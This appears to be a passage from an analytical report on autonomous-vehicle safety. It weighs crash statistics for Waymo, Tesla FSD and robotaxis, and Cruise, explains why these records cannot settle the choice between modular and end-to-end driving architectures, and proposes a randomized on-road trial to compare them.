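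Complaints are weak evidence about causes. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment*, a study of lane-centring systems, warns that owners report the behaviour they perceive and may not have the expertise to know how the system works. Complaints can still reveal a pattern. Several of the early red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA worked with state authorities to check whether the error was repeatable. Tesla then acted to fix the problem there. A repeatable error at one place suggests that something about the scene, such as the position of the lights, contributes to it, but does not show how the network turned that scene into a decision to go.

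Tesla's engineers can replay the recorded images, change the colour of one light and check whether the planned trajectory changes. NHTSA can demand data from Tesla, but it depends on Tesla to record and interpret the network's internal signals. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step, so the NTSB's staff could read the failure from a table.

### Traceable faults and frequent faults

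This difference creates a selection problem for anyone who counts documented faults. Let N be the number of dangerous failures in a fleet, r the share that reach the public record, and t the share of those for which investigators can name a faulty part. The number of documented faults is

D = N × r × t.

Suppose a modular fleet has 100 dangerous failures. If 90 percent are recorded and investigators trace 80 percent of those to a module or an interface, the fleet has 72 documented faults. Now suppose an end-to-end fleet of the same size has twice as many dangerous failures, and 90 percent are again recorded. If investigators can find an internal cause for only 20 percent of those, the fleet has 36 documented faults, half as many as the modular fleet.

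The figures are invented, but both shares vary in practice. The share r depends on how candid the company is. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing it of withholding this information. The share t depends on what the software records, which depends partly on the architecture. If the engineers of an integrated network train it to output object lists and predicted paths, and test that the planner uses them, t rises without any change in how often the car fails.

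Naming the module at fault can also mislead. In both the fatal and non-fatal cases above, any of several changes would have altered the outcome, and a company is likely to name the part it can most easily repair. Cruise blamed collision detection in its filing, but better tracking or a rule against moving after an impact might also have prevented the woman from being dragged. An interface fault in such a record therefore shows how this kind of fault can injure or kill. These records are not enough to estimate how often such faults occur, let alone whether they are more common than faults inside a single network that nobody has been able to name.

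The bias favours integrated designs only in some respects, because engineers can often remove a fault they can trace, as Uber did by retaining the tracking history. A fleet with a long list of documented faults may therefore be becoming safer. An end-to-end network with a short list may still be repeating an error that its engineers have retrained away only in some scenes. Determining which fleet is more dangerous requires counting all crashes, including those that no investigator can explain.

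## What road safety records can show

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far the cars drove. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but no national rule makes them report their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers mileage for driverless cars, so the best evidence on crash rates concerns a single company.

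### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The study is a preprint, and its mileage data come from Waymo.

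Waymo had to report many contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
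|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The ratio of 0.32 means Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it.

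The advantage also varied between cities. It was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though this is based on very few crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. This may mean that Waymo drove more on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage data needed to check.

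### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest update covers 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 182 crashes, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. Waymo's own staff do the analysis, and they published their method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

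Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had about three. Because three is a small count, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the estimate for human drivers is exact.

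The human figure is an estimate too. Waymo takes police reports from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate on the assumption that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

Waymo's cars also drive empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's California miles are empty. If half of all its miles were empty and none of the injury crashes happened on them, filling every car would double Waymo's rate to 1.34, still 64 percent below the human rate.

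Some critics object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested part of this objection in an insurance study over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. Waymo says a comparison with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

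### Tesla's two records

Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, cars using FSD in North America drove 9.48 billion miles in twelve months and had 1,579 major collisions (those that set off an airbag or another restraint), or one per 6.0 million miles. Tesla estimates one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, and reports one per 2.0 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with the safety aids on. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts as FSD's if the driver takes over at the last moment.

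The threefold gap between FSD and manually driven Teslas is more informative than the ninefold gap with the average driver, because the cars are much more alike. But owners choose when to use FSD. In the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, notes that 42 percent of FSD miles in the company's October report were off the highway, up from 36 percent eleven months earlier.

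A difference in road mix can by itself create a gap in collision rates. Suppose FSD and human drivers both have 0.1 collisions per million miles on highways and 0.5 elsewhere. If FSD drives 42 percent of its miles off the highway and humans drive 70 percent of theirs off the highway, the overall rates are 0.27 for FSD and 0.38 for humans. FSD would appear 29 percent safer even though the two are equally safe on each type of road.

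Results from Australia and New Zealand suggest that such differences matter. Teslas there drove 160 million kilometres with FSD and had 40 percent fewer collisions per kilometre than manually driven Teslas, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*. The FSD figure is based on about 90 collisions, so the interval around the 40 percent reduction runs from about 26 to 51 percent. In North America, the reduction was over 60 percent for both major and minor collisions.

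All these rates describe FSD together with the person supervising it, who has prevented an unknown number of crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That count includes the older Autopilot system, while Tesla's miles are for FSD alone, so dividing the crashes by those miles wouldn't give a valid crash rate.

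Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have a much shorter record. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) gives 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 paid miles up to mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles, nearly all with a safety monitor in the car. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Counting any unpaid miles between trips would lower the rate.

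The article compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, which was counted differently. Waymo's reports to NHTSA allow a closer comparison. Infobae gives 797 Waymo crashes in six months. At the company's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, that is about one crash per 125,000 miles. By this rough measure, Tesla's robotaxis crashed about twice as often as Waymo's cars.

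Wayve did not give a crash rate in the Reuters report that Claims Journal carried. NHTSA's records cover only US roads, so they exclude Wayve's driving in London and the Chinese operators' fleets in China.

### Why these rates do not compare architectures

The safety records of Waymo and Tesla are weak evidence for modular design over end-to-end networks, because neither company's system is a clear example of one architecture. Waymo now writes that the specialised modules of its early years had become "modular spaghetti", and that it has moved to fewer, larger models. Its crash rate combines miles from all its software versions. Tesla's network is an imperfect example of end-to-end design because it can produce readable outputs.

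The fleets also differ in almost everything else that affects crashes.

| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxis, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Roads | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas | All roads in North America | Austin |
| Person in charge in the car | None | The driver | Safety monitor on nearly all miles |
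| What counts as a crash | Someone is injured | An airbag or other restraint deploys | Any crash reported to NHTSA |
| Human comparison | Local police reports, adjusted | Tesla's estimate for the whole US | Tesla's estimate of minor collisions |

The two companies also use remote staff differently. Waymo's staff answer queries sent by a car that cannot confidently identify what its sensors detect, while Motorhead reports that Tesla's remote operators intervened in five robotaxi cases.

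Even fleets with similar equipment can have very different crash records. Cruise's cars, like Waymo's, carried lidar and used detailed maps. Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise's cars had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time it stopped, which gives about 8 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.56 for Waymo in San Francisco. Cruise's mileage is too imprecise for a proper comparison, and its cars may have driven on harder streets. Still, a fivefold gap between broadly similar designs suggests that differences in engineering quality and choice of streets could easily hide any effect of architecture.

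Comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have doesn't require the missing mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the car in front. This method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often, and most of the driverless crashes involved Waymo cars.

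Jang also shows how reporting practices distort such comparisons. Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash. Companies also tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, even after light damage. Reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers if any tow counts as a sign of severity, but no reversing crashes remain if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

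### What a record without deaths can prove

Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable result. A short calculation shows why. If the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is

e^(−rN).

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is e^(-rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. A record of N miles without a fatal crash therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/N.

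Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

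A fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound down to the human rate. It would need roughly 250 million to bring it down to the rate for the whole US, where a little over one person dies per 100 million miles on all roads.

Waymo has now driven further than that, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The bound rises to about 4.7/N with one fatal crash and 6.3/N with two. Over 271 million miles, that is 1.7 per 100 million miles with one and 2.3 with two. The human rate is 2.2, so one more fatal crash would change the conclusion. Waymo's software did not obviously cause this death, but the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not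 at fault.

### How many crashes a comparison needs

Comparing two automated fleets takes more data still, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose that two fleets drive the same distance and that one has 20 percent fewer crashes. If m is the number of crashes in the worse fleet, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/m + 1/(0.8m)) = (ln 0.8)².

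The solution is 354 crashes in one fleet and 283 in the other, an average of a little over 300. The distance the fleets must drive to record that many depends on which kinds of crash one counts. The table assumes that the worse fleet crashes at Waymo's rates.

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles each fleet must drive |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to NHTSA | About 8 | 44 million |
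| Any injury | 0.67 | 530 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.2 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 32 billion |

If Waymo split its cars evenly between two designs, each half would drive about 25 million miles a quarter, and comparing their injury crashes would take more than five years. Comparing all reported crashes would take under six months. But the car's or the other vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, and a design that causes fewer minor collisions may not injure fewer people.

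Larger differences would take less time to detect. If one architecture halved injury crashes, the difference would be detectable after each had driven 73 million miles, which would take about nine months. By then, one would have had 49 injury crashes and the other about 25.

These figures assume that the software stays the same, but companies keep changing it. Waymo's totals to March and to June 2026 imply about 26 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles between them, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 over all the miles before. The software may have improved, but chance could also explain the drop, because the interval for those three months runs from about 0.3 to 0.75. Waymo's human benchmark also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, which suggests that the mix of streets and cities had changed. A company that releases new software every few months never gathers enough injury crashes to measure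 one version precisely, and pooling the versions gives an average across several systems, some of which are no longer in use.

### A fair comparison on real roads

To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to build two or more driving systems for the same car, with the same sensors, maps, training data and computing budget. It could use the three versions proposed earlier for a simulator. Each version would first have to meet the company's ordinary standard for release, since nobody should use public roads to test a design they believe is unsafe.

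A computer would then randomly assign each car a version to run that day. Over many days, every version would get the same share of rain, night driving and difficult junctions. Each car's version should be hidden from the system that assigns trips and from the remote staff, who might otherwise watch one design more closely.

Before the first trip, the company would publish which crashes it will count, how many miles it will drive and what result would stop the trial early. Otherwise it could choose whichever outcome favoured its preferred design. People who do not know which version a car was running should classify the crash reports, much as the IIHS researchers did by agreement between two of the three. If a car has to switch software during the day, its crashes should still count against the version it was assigned that morning. The company would also have to freeze all the versions during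 the trial, or update them on the same schedule and accept that it is comparing two ways of developing software.

Such a trial would compare one team's modular car with the same team's integrated car. A team that has spent ten years on modules may build a poor end-to-end network, so other companies would have to repeat the trial before anyone could draw a general conclusion.

None of the crash rates above come from a trial of this kind. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and Tesla compares trips where its customers chose FSD with trips where they did not. A company that installs new software in part of its fleet first could at least choose those cars at random and publish the number of crashes and miles driven for both groups.
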